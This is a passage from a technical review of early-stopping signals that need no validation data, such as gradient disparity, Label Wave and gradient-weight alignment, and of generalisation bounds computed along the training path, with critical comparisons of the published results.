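The evidence-based criterion did best on small datasets. On a set of breast-cancer measurements with 200 training examples, the conventional approach had to set aside 60 for validation, and the validation loss fell throughout training, so it gave no stopping point. The evidence-based criterion stopped a little too early, but it allowed training on all 200 examples, and the test loss when it stopped was lower than any the conventional run reached. The result was similar on SECTOR, a set of company web pages sorted into 105 industries,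 with 6,412 training examples. On MNIST, with 10,000 images for validation, the criterion matched or beat the validation set in three runs with minibatches. In a fourth run, which used the whole training set at every step, it stopped too early, at a test loss of about 0.12 instead of 0.09.

These early stops all happen because the criterion uses the size of the sampling error but not its direction, so it has to assume that training passes a better point on its way to the lowest training loss. Mahsereci and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the starting weights led to no overfitting, and the criterion stopped well before the test loss had finished falling. The same problem arises with an image classifier whose test accuracy rises until the last epoch.

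### The distance between minibatch gradients

Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, measure what a step on one minibatch costs another. Suppose the next step could use minibatch 1 or minibatch 2. The penalty for minibatch 2 is its loss after a step on minibatch 1, minus its loss after a step on itself. If the two examples above stand in for the minibatches, the penalty is 0.004 when the gradients agree and 0.196 when they conflict. Adding the penalties for both minibatches, and treating the loss as a straight line over so short a step, gives

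penalty₁ + penalty₂ ≈ γ ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

where γ is the learning rate and ‖g₁ − g₂‖ is the distance between the two gradients. For the two examples, this comes to 0.008 and 0.392. Forouzesh and Thiran also proved an upper bound on the expected penalties that does not treat the loss as a straight line. Under the assumption of normally distributed noise in the weights, the bound depends on the same distance.

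Gradient disparity is this distance, ‖g₁ − g₂‖, averaged over all ten pairs of five minibatches. Gradients shrink as the loss falls, so the raw distance could shrink even as conflict grows. To correct for this, the method divides the losses in each minibatch by their standard deviation before computing the gradients. One version of the stopping rule ends training once disparity has risen in five epochs in total, and the other once it has risen in five consecutive epochs.

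Forouzesh and Thiran compare the rule with k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and trains k networks, each with a different part held out for validation. They focus on small and noisy datasets. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, was trained on 256 MNIST digits and reached 79.12% test accuracy when stopped using gradient disparity, compared with 62.62% using five-fold cross-validation. Another convolutional network, trained on 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, reached 36.96% and 35.98%, respectively.

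The large gap on MNIST depends heavily on stopping after five rises. When both methods waited for 20 rises instead, accuracy was 87.28% with gradient disparity and 84.84% with cross-validation, so the gap shrank from 16.5 points to 2.4. Each cross-validation network also trained on only 80% of the data. On all of MNIST with half the labels random, the methods were nearly tied, at 97.32% and 97.28%. On 1,280 images from CIFAR-100 with half the labels random, accuracy was 3.68% with gradient disparity and 1.59% with cross-validation, but guessing gives 1%, so neither network was usable. In the most practical test, on 1,130 knee scans, gradient disparity raised ROC-AUC by 0.6 to 2.2 points, measured on only 120 patients.

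They also compared gradient disparity with rival signals, and the results complicate the idea that agreement among training examples shows when to stop. They used each signal to stop AlexNet on MNIST with half of the labels random. Gradient disparity gave a test error of 16.66%, cross-validation 17.86% and the evidence-based criterion 24.63%, while training to the end gave 25.72%. The cosine between minibatch gradients, which is the most direct measure of coherence, gave 35.68%. It was also worse than not stopping on CIFAR-10 with clean labels. The rule was to stop at the cosine's fifth fall, which may suit the cosine badly, but the cosine itself was also nearly uncorrelated with test accuracy (about -0.01) for a ResNet-18 trained on 12,800 CIFAR-10 images with different amounts of label noise.

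Gradient disparity depends on both the lengths and the directions of the gradients. Forouzesh and Thiran suspect that most of it is the variance of the gradients, which also appears in proven bounds on the generalisation gap. When they used that variance as the stopping signal instead, they got the same results as with gradient disparity in all four test settings.

### Counting the predictions that change

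Yuan, Feng and Liu (2024), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, do not use gradients at all. They look for the effect of conflict on the network's predictions for its own training images. When the network starts to fit a cat with the label "truck", it also disturbs its predictions for correctly labelled cats. Their method, Label Wave, has three steps:

1. After each epoch t, count the training examples whose predicted class differs from the one after epoch t − 1. Call the count PCₜ.
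2. Smooth it by averaging over the last k epochs: PC′ₜ = (PCₜ + PCₜ₋₁ + … + PCₜ₋ₖ₊₁)/k.
3. Stop at the first local minimum of PC′ₜ. In practice, training continues for a few more epochs to check that the smoothed count does not fall below this value, and then goes back to the version of the network saved at the minimum.

The method grew out of runs on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise. The count and the test error fell together early in training, then both rose when the network began to fit the wrong labels in earnest. After this, fewer than half of the correctly labelled training images kept their correct prediction for eight epochs in a row. Yuan and colleagues call this stage "learning confusing patterns". Later the count fell again as the network's predictions settled on the memorised labels. In one such test, the smoothed count had a Pearson correlation of -0.96 with test accuracy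 when k was 3.

With 40% of the labels wrong, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 81.61% test accuracy at Label Wave's stopping point, compared with 81.76% at the best epoch, which can be identified only with the test labels. Choosing the epoch with a validation set of 5% of the data gave 80.29%, and with 30% it gave 77.38%. On CIFAR-100, Label Wave reached 50.96%, compared with 49.69% for the 5% validation set and 51.05% at the best epoch. Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with six training methods designed for noisy labels, and Label Wave scored higher each time, although for one of them its lead over the 5% set on CIFAR-10 was only 0.22 points, less than the standard deviation across runs.

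Over dozens of other settings, Label Wave ended between 0.13 and 0.93 points below the best epoch. In two cells of that table, for a learning rate of 0.01 and for minibatches of 64, Label Wave scores higher than the best epoch. This is impossible if both figures come from the same runs, but the discrepancies are below 0.4 points and do not change the overall result.

Other rules monitor the network's internal activations. Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, correlate the activations of every pair of units over the training set after each epoch and treat the correlations as link strengths in a graph. They measure how much the pattern of loops in this graph has changed since the previous epoch, and stop training when the change stops shrinking. On small fully connected networks, five versions of their method were 1.6 to 2.7 points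 more accurate on MNIST, and 0.7 to 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, than a rule that trained on 5% of the images and validated on another 5%. An older method based on topology stopped 10 to 17 epochs later on Fashion-MNIST and was 0.5 to 1.4 points more accurate than theirs. These rules detect when a network has stopped reorganising itself, which need not be when it starts to memorise.

### Comparing each example with the weights

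Hölzl and colleagues also use the direction of the gradients, but they compare every example with the same reference, the network's own weights. The weights are their starting values plus every training step so far, so they roughly record where the examples have pulled them overall. An example agrees with this record if it would push the weights further in their current direction, and conflicts with it if it would push them back. The formal motivation is a theorem that, when a network can classify its data perfectly, the weights eventually settle into a fixed direction and the gradient lines up with it. Hölzl and colleagues hypothesise that the same alignment goes with good generalisation on real, noisy data, and test this in experiments.

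Gradient-Weight Alignment (GWA) uses only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features for an image into class scores. There, the gradient is just the features multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so it costs almost nothing to compute. Including earlier layers made the signal worse. For each example i, with last-layer gradient gᵢ and last-layer weights w, the alignment is

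aᵢ = −(gᵢ · w) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖w‖)

which is the cosine between the weights and the direction that lowers the example's loss. The scores for one epoch are then combined into

GWA = mean of the aᵢ / (excess kurtosis of the aᵢ + 1.2)

Excess kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. It is 0 for a normal distribution and -1.2 for a uniform one. If the mean alignment is 0.06, GWA is 0.05 when the scores are normally distributed and 0.014 when their excess kurtosis is 3, so a few examples with extreme scores lower GWA. The stopping rule picks the epoch with the highest GWA after the first 10% of training. Because the rule needs the whole curve, it saves labelled data but not training time. On ImageNet it added about 2.5 seconds to each epoch, whereas one pass over a 1% validation set took 16 seconds.

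The formula can fail when the distribution of alignment scores has two separate peaks, because its excess kurtosis can then be as low as -2, which makes the denominator negative. Hölzl and colleagues report that the scores do sometimes split into two peaks, usually late in training, and count this among the cases where GWA fails.

The scores of individual images support the idea of conflict. In a run on the version of CIFAR-10-N with 40% wrong labels, mislabelled images tended to have negative scores, and their scores were furthest from those of correctly labelled images around epoch 50, close to the best stopping point. Across the run's epochs, GWA had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with validation accuracy and 0.56 with training accuracy, while gradient length had a correlation of 0.24 with validation accuracy and 0.90 with training accuracy.

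With entirely random labels, GWA began near zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn, but it rose sharply as the network memorised the labels and only later decayed. A user who looked only for a peak would have found one, even though test accuracy was at chance level throughout.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hölzl and colleagues compared GWA with gradient disparity, Label Wave and validation sets holding 10% and 1% of the training images. They trained a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt from scratch on CIFAR-10, on two versions of CIFAR-10-N with 9% and 17% of the labels wrong, and on ImageNet-1k. For the three methods without validation sets, they trained on all the images. Every run took the same number of steps. The ImageNet results cover three test sets: the standard one, a newer set of photographs called V2, and ReaL, which has corrected labels for the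 standard images. The table gives the mean test accuracy, in per cent, of three runs, with the difference between the best and worst runs in parentheses.

| Network and test | 10% validation | 1% validation | Label Wave | Gradient disparity | GWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 (1.14) | 79.99 (1.25) | 81.00 (1.28) | 79.22 (11.0) | 81.57 (0.96) |
| Transformer, 9% noise | 78.31 (1.32) | 78.70 (1.97) | 78.37 (1.23) | 77.56 (1.76) | 78.93 (0.91) |
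| Transformer, 17% noise | 75.23 (0.27) | 74.75 (3.06) | 75.02 (0.27) | 74.66 (1.33) | 75.70 (0.80) |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 73.01 (0.25) | 73.46 (0.28) | 73.02 (0.08) | 67.22 (13.65) | 73.28 (0.23) |
| Transformer, ImageNet V2 | 60.01 (0.51) | 60.52 (0.39) | 60.05 (0.28) | 54.59 (13.2) | 60.53 (0.53) |
| Transformer, ImageNet ReaL | 79.68 (0.36) | 80.14 (0.28) | 79.66 (0.34) | 74.25 (12.8) | 79.95 (0.13) |
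| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 (0.71) | 90.62 (1.40) | 89.84 (1.12) | 89.25 (1.14) | 89.73 (0.40) |
| ConvNeXt, 9% noise | 85.33 (1.09) | 86.05 (0.63) | 85.14 (0.90) | 84.95 (0.63) | 86.08 (2.30) |
| ConvNeXt, 17% noise | 82.30 (1.44) | 83.01 (0.73) | 81.15 (1.89) | 81.71 (1.26) | 82.55 (0.56) |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 (0.28) | 71.60 (0.31) | 71.23 (0.37) | 71.23 (0.37) | 71.25 (1.25) |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet V2 | 58.38 (0.31) | 58.71 (0.49) | 58.36 (0.46) | 58.36 (0.46) | 58.62 (1.15) |
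| ConvNeXt, ImageNet ReaL | 78.70 (0.41) | 79.01 (0.38) | 78.70 (0.40) | 78.70 (0.40) | 78.74 (1.24) |

Hölzl and colleagues conclude that GWA matches or outperforms most of the alternatives, and suggest that it can make held-out validation sets redundant. GWA beats the 10% validation set in 11 of the 12 rows, but the margin is larger than the spread between runs of both methods in only one row, the transformer on the standard ImageNet test, where GWA leads by 0.27 points. With three runs per cell, most of these differences could be due to chance.

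The 1% validation set has the best score in seven rows and GWA in the other five. Two of GWA's leads are only 0.01 and 0.03 points. GWA's clear advantage is with the transformer on CIFAR-10, where 1% of the data is only 500 images. On ImageNet, where 1% is more than 12,000 images, the validation set scores 0.18 points higher than GWA on average. The three ImageNet tests use the same trained networks, so they are not independent.

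The ConvNeXt results on ImageNet are a poor test of stopping rules. Label Wave and gradient disparity both score 71.23% because neither stopped early, so that is the accuracy of training to the end. GWA scores 71.25%, which is 0.02 points higher.

GWA's advantage over the 10% validation set seems to come from the extra training images, not from a better choice of epoch. When Hölzl and colleagues trained all the methods on the same 90% of the images, GWA trailed the validation set in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.01 to 0.35 points. GWA therefore finds a stopping point nearly as good as that of a large validation set, and lets the network train on the images that set would have used.

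Gradient disparity failed badly as a stopping signal in the comparison by Hölzl and colleagues. The version that counts five rises in total always stopped too early, and the version that needs five rises in a row did not trigger in most runs. On the transformer, this led to a spread of 11 to 14 points between runs on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Forouzesh and Thiran, whose derivation covers plain stochastic gradient descent, had cautioned that disparity alone might be insufficient with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the size of its past gradients. Every network in the comparison was trained with Adam or a close variant. But Forouzesh and Thiran still found a suitable stopping point in their own experiments with Adam, so the optimiser may not fully explain the failure.

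Label Wave nearly tied with the 10% validation set. The two are within 0.21 points of each other in 11 of the 12 rows, and Label Wave is 1.15 points behind in the other. Hölzl and colleagues write that it did not outperform the validation baselines in any experiment, but in their table it is, for example, a full point ahead of the 1% set on clean CIFAR-10 with the transformer. Still, a near-tie is a weak result, because Label Wave had 11% more training images than the 10% baseline.

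Hölzl and colleagues also fine-tuned a large transformer, pretrained on a bigger image collection, on three datasets. GWA fell in the first epochs and then rose, so they changed the rule to find this initial minimum first and take the maximum after it. With the new rule, stopping by GWA gave an accuracy within 0.13 points of stopping by the 1% validation set in every test. This is weaker evidence than the results for networks trained from scratch, because they adjusted the rule after seeing how GWA behaved.

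### Why Label Wave does better in its own tests

On CIFAR-10, Label Wave beat a 10% validation set by 1.7 points in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, but it only tied in those by Hölzl and colleagues. One difference is the amount of label noise. Yuan and colleagues mostly used 20% to 80% wrong labels, and 40% in the comparisons with validation sets described above, while Hölzl and colleagues used at most 17%. With fewer wrong labels, there is less overfitting to avoid and less disturbance for the count to detect.

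Yuan and colleagues write that Label Wave does not apply when there is very little or no label noise, and that it may also fail under strong regularisation. In these cases the stage of confusion never occurs, so the count has no early minimum. They add that stopping early may then be unnecessary, which fits the ConvNeXt results on ImageNet.

But the amount of noise cannot fully explain the different results. On CIFAR-10-N with 40% wrong labels, Label Wave did not detect the overfitting in the run by Hölzl and colleagues, but Yuan and colleagues used the same noisy labels and came within 0.25 points of the best epoch's accuracy. The learning rate is a plausible reason. Yuan and colleagues keep it fixed at 0.01 in their standard recipe, while Hölzl and colleagues lower it gradually towards zero. Smaller steps change fewer predictions, so the number of changed predictions would tend to keep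 falling under such a schedule, even as the network fits wrong labels. Neither group tested this explanation.

The baselines also differ in the size of their validation sets. Those behind the accuracy figures above held 5% to 30% of the data, whereas Hölzl and colleagues used 10% and 1%. Yuan and colleagues also tried held-out sets of 250 to 16,000 images, and found that larger sets gave a more precise stopping epoch but left fewer images to train on.

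### Knowing when to stop is not knowing the accuracy

A stopping rule can find a near-best epoch in a poor run as well as in a good one. Label Wave stopped within 0.51 points of the best epoch's test accuracy in a run that peaked at 20.59%, with 80% of the labels wrong, and within 0.35 points in a run that peaked at 85.91%. The position of the minimum doesn't indicate which network is more accurate.

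To compare networks, the signal's values must have the same meaning across runs. Hölzl and colleagues tested this using the mean alignment without the kurtosis correction. For each run on CIFAR-10 and its noisy versions, they compared the highest value reached during training with the final test accuracy. They report high Pearson and Spearman correlations (p < 0.001) for the ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, and an even stronger correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C.

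This evidence is limited because the differences in accuracy come largely from label noise that the experimenters added. In the table above, going from clean labels to 17% noise lowers the ConvNeXt's accuracy by about seven points and the transformer's by about six, whereas repeated runs of the same setting usually differ by one or two. Wrong labels lower test accuracy, and they also directly lower the mean alignment because mislabelled images tend to conflict with the weights. A signal that only estimated the share of wrong labels would therefore also correlate strongly with accuracy across these runs. An engineer choosing hyperparameters compares runs on one dataset with a fixed amount of noise, and the correlation across noise levels does not show that alignment could rank those runs.

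Alignment scores also depend on the size of the network. The cosine between two vectors tends to shrink as they gain entries, so networks with more internal features have lower scores for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Hölzl and colleagues reduce this problem by projecting every network's features down to 192 numbers before computing the scores.

Besides the labels, Forouzesh and Thiran varied the size of the training set, the minibatch size and the width of the network, one at a time, and compared gradient disparity with test error after training. On CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlations were 0.89 across minibatch sizes and 0.94 across widths of convolutional networks. To compare widths, they divided disparity by the square root of the number of weights. The relation did not hold for very large minibatches. With 512 images in each, disparity fell because averaging over more images makes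 any two gradients more alike, so its value could not be compared with values from smaller minibatches. It still gave a good stopping point for each network.

### When test error falls twice

All of these rules assume that test error falls, reaches a minimum and then rises. Sometimes it then falls again, an effect known as epoch-wise double descent. To produce this effect in *Optimization Variance*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021) shuffled 20% of the training labels and trained two kinds of convolutional network for 250 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

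To find the cause, they trained five networks, each on a random half of the data, and let them vote on every test image. The error of the vote, which they call the bias, fell quickly and then stayed low. The rest of the test error came from the variance, which is how often single networks disagreed with the vote. The variance fell, rose and fell again along with the test error, matching even its small fluctuations. They could not explain why the variance shrinks late in training. According to their summary of earlier work, Heckel and Yilmaz had traced the effect to parts of the network that learn at different epochs.

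Training five networks to watch one is expensive, and measuring their error takes labelled test images. Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, which they call optimization variance. From the current weights, they try out the next update with several different minibatches, always starting from the same point. They then compare the class scores that the resulting networks give to the same training image:

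OV = average squared distance of the scores from their mean / average squared size of the scores

The value is high when the choice of minibatch strongly affects what the network computes, which is another form of conflict among examples. Averaged over 1,000 training images, it moved opposite to test accuracy in most runs, including during the second improvement, although it did not clearly show the double descent in one network.

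Tracking test error is easier than choosing when to stop. Forouzesh and Thiran stopped training at the fifth rise in optimization variance. On MNIST with half of the labels random, this gave a test error of 34.36%, compared with 25.72% for training to the end. Any rule that waits for a fixed number of rises will stop before a second descent, or even earlier if the curve is jagged.

Label Wave is designed to stop training at the first minimum in the count of changed predictions. In the runs of Yuan and colleagues this was the right choice, because test error rose after the minimum and stayed high. The count nonetheless fell again late in those runs, as the network settled on its memorised labels. When double descent occurs, test error also falls again late in training, so a late fall in the count is not enough to determine whether test accuracy is recovering or remains poor.

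GWA picks the epoch where its value is highest over the whole schedule, so it could in principle pick one from the second descent. Hölzl and colleagues did not test it on such a run, and late in training the alignment scores tend to split into two peaks, which makes the formula unreliable. Forouzesh and Thiran leave double descent to future work. An engineer who suspects double descent has to train to the end, and then still needs a way to decide which of the two low points in test error is lower.

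## Bounds computed along the path of training

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the generalisation gap. Classical bounds hold for every setting of the weights, including settings that memorise random labels, so for large networks the limit is too high to be useful. A training run visits only a small part of the space of possible weights, so several groups have proved bounds that depend on the path it takes. Unlike Hardt and colleagues' stability bounds, these use the losses, gradients or weights recorded during training, and some groups suggest computing them to predict the gap.

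### Adding up the gap one update at a time

Fu and colleagues start with bookkeeping. Take the gap to be test loss minus training loss. The starting weights do not depend on the training data, so the expected gap before training is zero. Each update then changes both losses, and the gap grows by the change in test loss minus the change in training loss. An invented run with three updates shows the sum:

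| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Test loss | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Added to the gap | | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

The additions sum to the final gap, 0.85. The third update lowered the training loss least but added most to the gap, because the test loss rose.

The test-loss row needs new data. To remove it, Fu and colleagues treat the loss as a straight line over one small step. Write g for the gradient over the training set and p for the population gradient, which is the average over all possible examples. A step with learning rate η lowers the training loss by η g·g and the test loss by η g·p, so it adds

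η g · (g − p)

to the gap. If g has length 1 and p has a component of 0.8 in the same direction, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the training loss by 0.1 and the test loss by 0.08, and adds 0.02 to the gap. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the addition has to be either estimated or bounded.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, treat each example in a minibatch as a test set of one for the others. They estimate how much a step lowers the loss on new data from the average dot product between the gradients of different examples. For the two agreeing gradients in the previous section, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the training loss by 0.098 and the estimated loss on new data by 0.096, so the gap grows by 0.002. For the conflicting pair, it grows by 0.098. Like the recorded training loss, the estimate is unbiased only in the first epoch.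 Litman and Guo use it to change the optimiser so that a weight is updated only if the weight's squared average gradient exceeds the sampling error. Mahsereci and colleagues' stopping rule averages nearly the same comparison over all weights.

### A bound from the spread of the gradients

Fu and colleagues bound the additions instead. Their theorem limits the expected gap to γ′ × V × C, plus a term that shrinks with the learning rate. The part that depends most on the path is

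C = (2/√n) × (d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + … + d_T r_T)

where n is the number of training examples, d_t is the drop in training loss at step t, and

r_t = √(1 + Tr Σ_t / ‖g_t‖²)

Tr Σ_t is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all weights. The ratio r_t is therefore the typical length of one example's gradient divided by the length of the average gradient. It is 1.01 for the agreeing pair and 7.07 for the conflicting pair, so the same drop in training loss counts seven times as much when the examples conflict. If the three updates above came from 50,000 examples and had ratios of 3, 10 and 100, they would contribute 0.03, 0.06 and 0.22 to C, so the last update would make up most of the total even though its drop in loss is small.

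The argument depends on the assumption that the population gradient is never longer than a constant γ times the training gradient anywhere on the path. Otherwise, the training gradient could vanish while the population gradient stayed large, as roughly happens when a network fits its training set almost perfectly, and no measurement on the training set would limit the gap. Fu and colleagues checked the assumption on VGG13, a convolutional network, by comparing the training gradient with the gradient on a second, independent sample. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the ratio stayed near 1 early in training and climbed once the training loss became small. They also prove a relaxed version with an extra term for this late stage. Checking when the assumption starts to fail requires held-out data, which the method is supposed to avoid.

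In their experiments, Fu and colleagues leave out γ′ and V and track only C. Over a training run, the sum of the training loss and C changed in a similar way to the test loss. C rose with the gap as they added label noise, and it also followed changes in the gap across small learning rates.

Leaving out V makes the bound look much tighter than it is. V is the largest ratio, along the path, of the length of the average gradient to the typical difference between the contributions of two random parts of the training set. That difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as random signs cancel, so V is at least √n/r_t at every step, which cancels the 1/√n in C. Fu and colleagues treat V as independent of n. If the training loss falls at every step, γ′ × V × C is at least 2γ′ times the total drop in training loss. For the run above, that is at least 4.5γ′, where γ′ is about 1 or more, while the true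 gap is 0.85. On a toy problem with a linear model and 100 training examples, Fu and colleagues calculated a bound of 3.62 for a true gap of 1.49, compared with 4.04 for Hardt and colleagues' bound.

### What a bound can do for prediction

A bound above 100% on the error rate excludes nothing, since no network can do worse than that, but it may still rank networks correctly. For example, bounds of 400% and 900% correctly rank two networks with gaps of 5 and 12 points. The theorem would also hold if the gaps were 12 and 5, since both would still lie below their bounds, so it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Only experiments can support the claim that a bound ranks networks correctly. A quantity taken from a bound can also correlate with the gap in networks that break the theorem's assumptions.

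Early stopping requires more than a bound that correlates with the gap. The test loss is the training loss plus the gap, so a stopping rule has to add a predicted gap to the training loss and find the minimum. In the three-update run, the true sums are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.9, so training should stop after the second update. If a bound is exactly three times the gap, its correlation with the gap is perfect, but the sums become 1.6, 1.8 and 2.6. The rule would then stop after the first update, at a test loss of 1.2 instead of 0.8.

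A high correlation within one run is also weak evidence, and comparing different runs is a better test. C grows whenever the training loss falls, and the gap usually grows during training too, so even the epoch number would correlate with the gap.

### The bound for gradient flow

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In this limit, an exact formula gives the final loss on any example. It equals the starting loss minus the average, over the training examples, of the dot product between that example's gradient and each training example's gradient, added up over training time. Chen and colleagues then prove that replacing the training set with another sample changes these accumulated dot products little. This limits which networks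 training could have reached. The main term of the resulting bound is

Γ = (2/√n) × √((L₀ − L_T) × M)

where L₀ − L_T is the total drop in training loss. M is the squared length of one example's gradient, averaged over the training set and added up over training time.

Γ is computed from the same quantities as C, and under gradient flow C is never larger than Γ. But the theorem for Γ, which assumes a loss between 0 and 1, has no unknown constant multiplying Γ. It adds two terms to Γ, one of which is about 0.04 for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. The other can be about as large as Γ when the loss is not convex and training is long, so Γ alone is not a guaranteed bound. For minibatch training there is instead an extra term of order T/√n, where T is the training time, and in a long enough run it exceeds the largest possible loss.

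Chen and colleagues computed Γ for a ResNet-18 trained with minibatches on all of CIFAR-10 and found that it followed the true gap closely over the run. They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, and Γ rose and then levelled off, as the gap did. An older bound based on the size of the weights came to 12,557.3 for the same network, far above any possible loss. When they replaced part of the labels with random ones, both Γ and the gap grew with the share of random labels. This comparison between runs is stronger evidence than the first two results, though changing the labels is the easiest way to produce large differences in the gap.

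They suggest monitoring Γ to decide when to stop training without test data, and using Γ to compare architectures. The stopping rule would need Γ to have the right scale, as in the example above.

### Measuring the shape of the path

Other bounds use the shape of the path instead of the gradients along it. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most of them share one form. With high probability, the largest gap anywhere on the path is at most roughly

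√((complexity of the path + dependence on the data + log(1/ζ)) / n)

where ζ is the allowed chance that the bound fails.

One measure of the path's complexity is its fractal dimension, which describes how quickly the number of balls needed to cover the path grows as their radius shrinks. If halving the radius doubles the number, as it does for a smooth curve, the dimension is 1. If the path is so jagged that halving the radius quadruples the number, the dimension is 2, the same as a surface's. The training path of a network with a million weights can have a dimension far below a million, which would explain a small gap between training and test accuracy.

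Counting balls is impractical in so many dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and Guibas, 2021) instead uses the persistent homology dimension, which software can estimate from a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins a set of points. The method samples k points from the path and measures how fast the tree's total length grows with k. If the length grows as k to the power m, the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − m), so growth in proportion to √k gives a dimension of 2. According to *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), lower estimates went with smaller accuracy gaps on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

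Real training produces a finite list of points, and the dimension of any finite set is zero. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) therefore uses the tree itself, summing the lengths of its links, each raised to a power α. It also uses magnitude, which is roughly the number of distinct points at a chosen scale s. Two points at distance d have a magnitude of 2/(1 + e^(−sd)), which is close to 1 if they nearly coincide and close to 2 if they are far apart.

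The second term in the survey's formula measures how strongly the path depends on the particular training set. Leroux and colleagues call it intractable for practical optimisers, and the newest proofs replace it with an assumption about stability. Experiments therefore test only whether the complexity term correlates with the gap.

### The learning rate as an alternative explanation

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) published the main criticism of these measures in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. They repeated earlier experiments with 36 combinations of learning rate and minibatch size, six of each, for each network and dataset. They trained each network to convergence, then took the points on the path from 5,000 further steps. They estimated the dimension with the straight-line distance between weights and with a loss-based distance, the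 average difference between two networks' losses on the training examples. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations between these estimates and the accuracy gap.

| Network and data | Dimension, straight-line | Dimension, loss-based | Learning rate ÷ minibatch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-layer perceptron, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | -0.95 |
| 7-layer perceptron, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | -0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | -0.31 | -0.98 |

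The ratio in the last column is known before training starts, and it ranks the classifiers better than either dimension. The dimensions did better on the regression task of predicting California house prices (0.45 to 0.78, against 0.15 and 0.29 for the ratio). The value of -0.31, which contradicts the theory and the earlier results, came from several AlexNets with high learning rates, very high dimensions and small gaps. Tan and colleagues could not find out why the earlier experiments had no such networks.

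Tan and colleagues then held the minibatch size fixed and statistically removed the effect of the learning rate. For most minibatch sizes, the learning rate could explain the whole correlation between the straight-line dimension and the gap. The loss-based dimension held up better, and they suggest it may be more suitable. A stricter test on MNIST showed no link between either dimension and the gap after accounting for the settings.

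Tan and colleagues created large differences in the gap in two other ways. First, they started some networks from weights prepared to generalise badly. For a 5-layer perceptron on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the gap was larger with these weights, but neither dimension was higher. Second, they varied the width of convolutional networks, whose test accuracy does not change steadily with width. Neither dimension tracked the gap correctly across widths.

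Later work by Tolga Birdal and Umut Şimşekli, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, comes closest to a reply to Tan and colleagues. It does not answer them directly, but the persistent homology dimensions also failed in one of its tests.

### Training that never settles

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) covers the large step sizes that Fu and colleagues' derivation leaves out. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. On a parabola with curvature h, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 22, the factor is −1.2, so each step overshoots the minimum and ends up further away. This happens when h exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. In real networks, sharpness often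 hovers around this threshold while the loss keeps falling, a regime called the edge of stability. The weights do not settle at one point but keep moving within a bounded set.

Tuci and colleagues measure the complexity of that set. For each direction, they take the logarithm of the factor by which one step stretches a small displacement, at its worst over the set, and average it over the random minibatches. Call these values λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. If j is the largest number of them whose sum is not negative, the sharpness dimension is

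j + (λ₁ + … + λ_j) / |λ_(j+1)|

If the values are 0.2, 0.1, -0.1 and -0.5, the first three sum to 0.2 and adding the fourth makes the sum negative, so the sharpness dimension is 3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4. Ordinary sharpness depends only on the steepest direction.

The theorem's main term is 4B√(dimension × log(1/δ)/n), where B is the largest possible loss, δ is a small distance and n is the number of training examples. With B = 1, δ = 0.01 and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this term exceeds 1 once the dimension passes about 800. The theorem also assumes that the update is a smooth function of the weights. This is false for the ReLU networks in the MNIST experiments, because ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has a kink. The experimental results therefore have to be judged without support from the theorem.

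In the first, Tuci and colleagues trained a 3-layer perceptron with 12,960 weights on MNIST, using five learning rates and five minibatch sizes. The sharpness dimension tracked the gap best, tree lengths correlated with it weakly, and neither persistent homology dimension tracked it. On a larger perceptron with 278,800 weights, the best measure depended on the score used. The sharpness dimension had the highest Kendall correlation over the whole grid, but a persistent homology dimension scored slightly higher when only one setting varied at a time.

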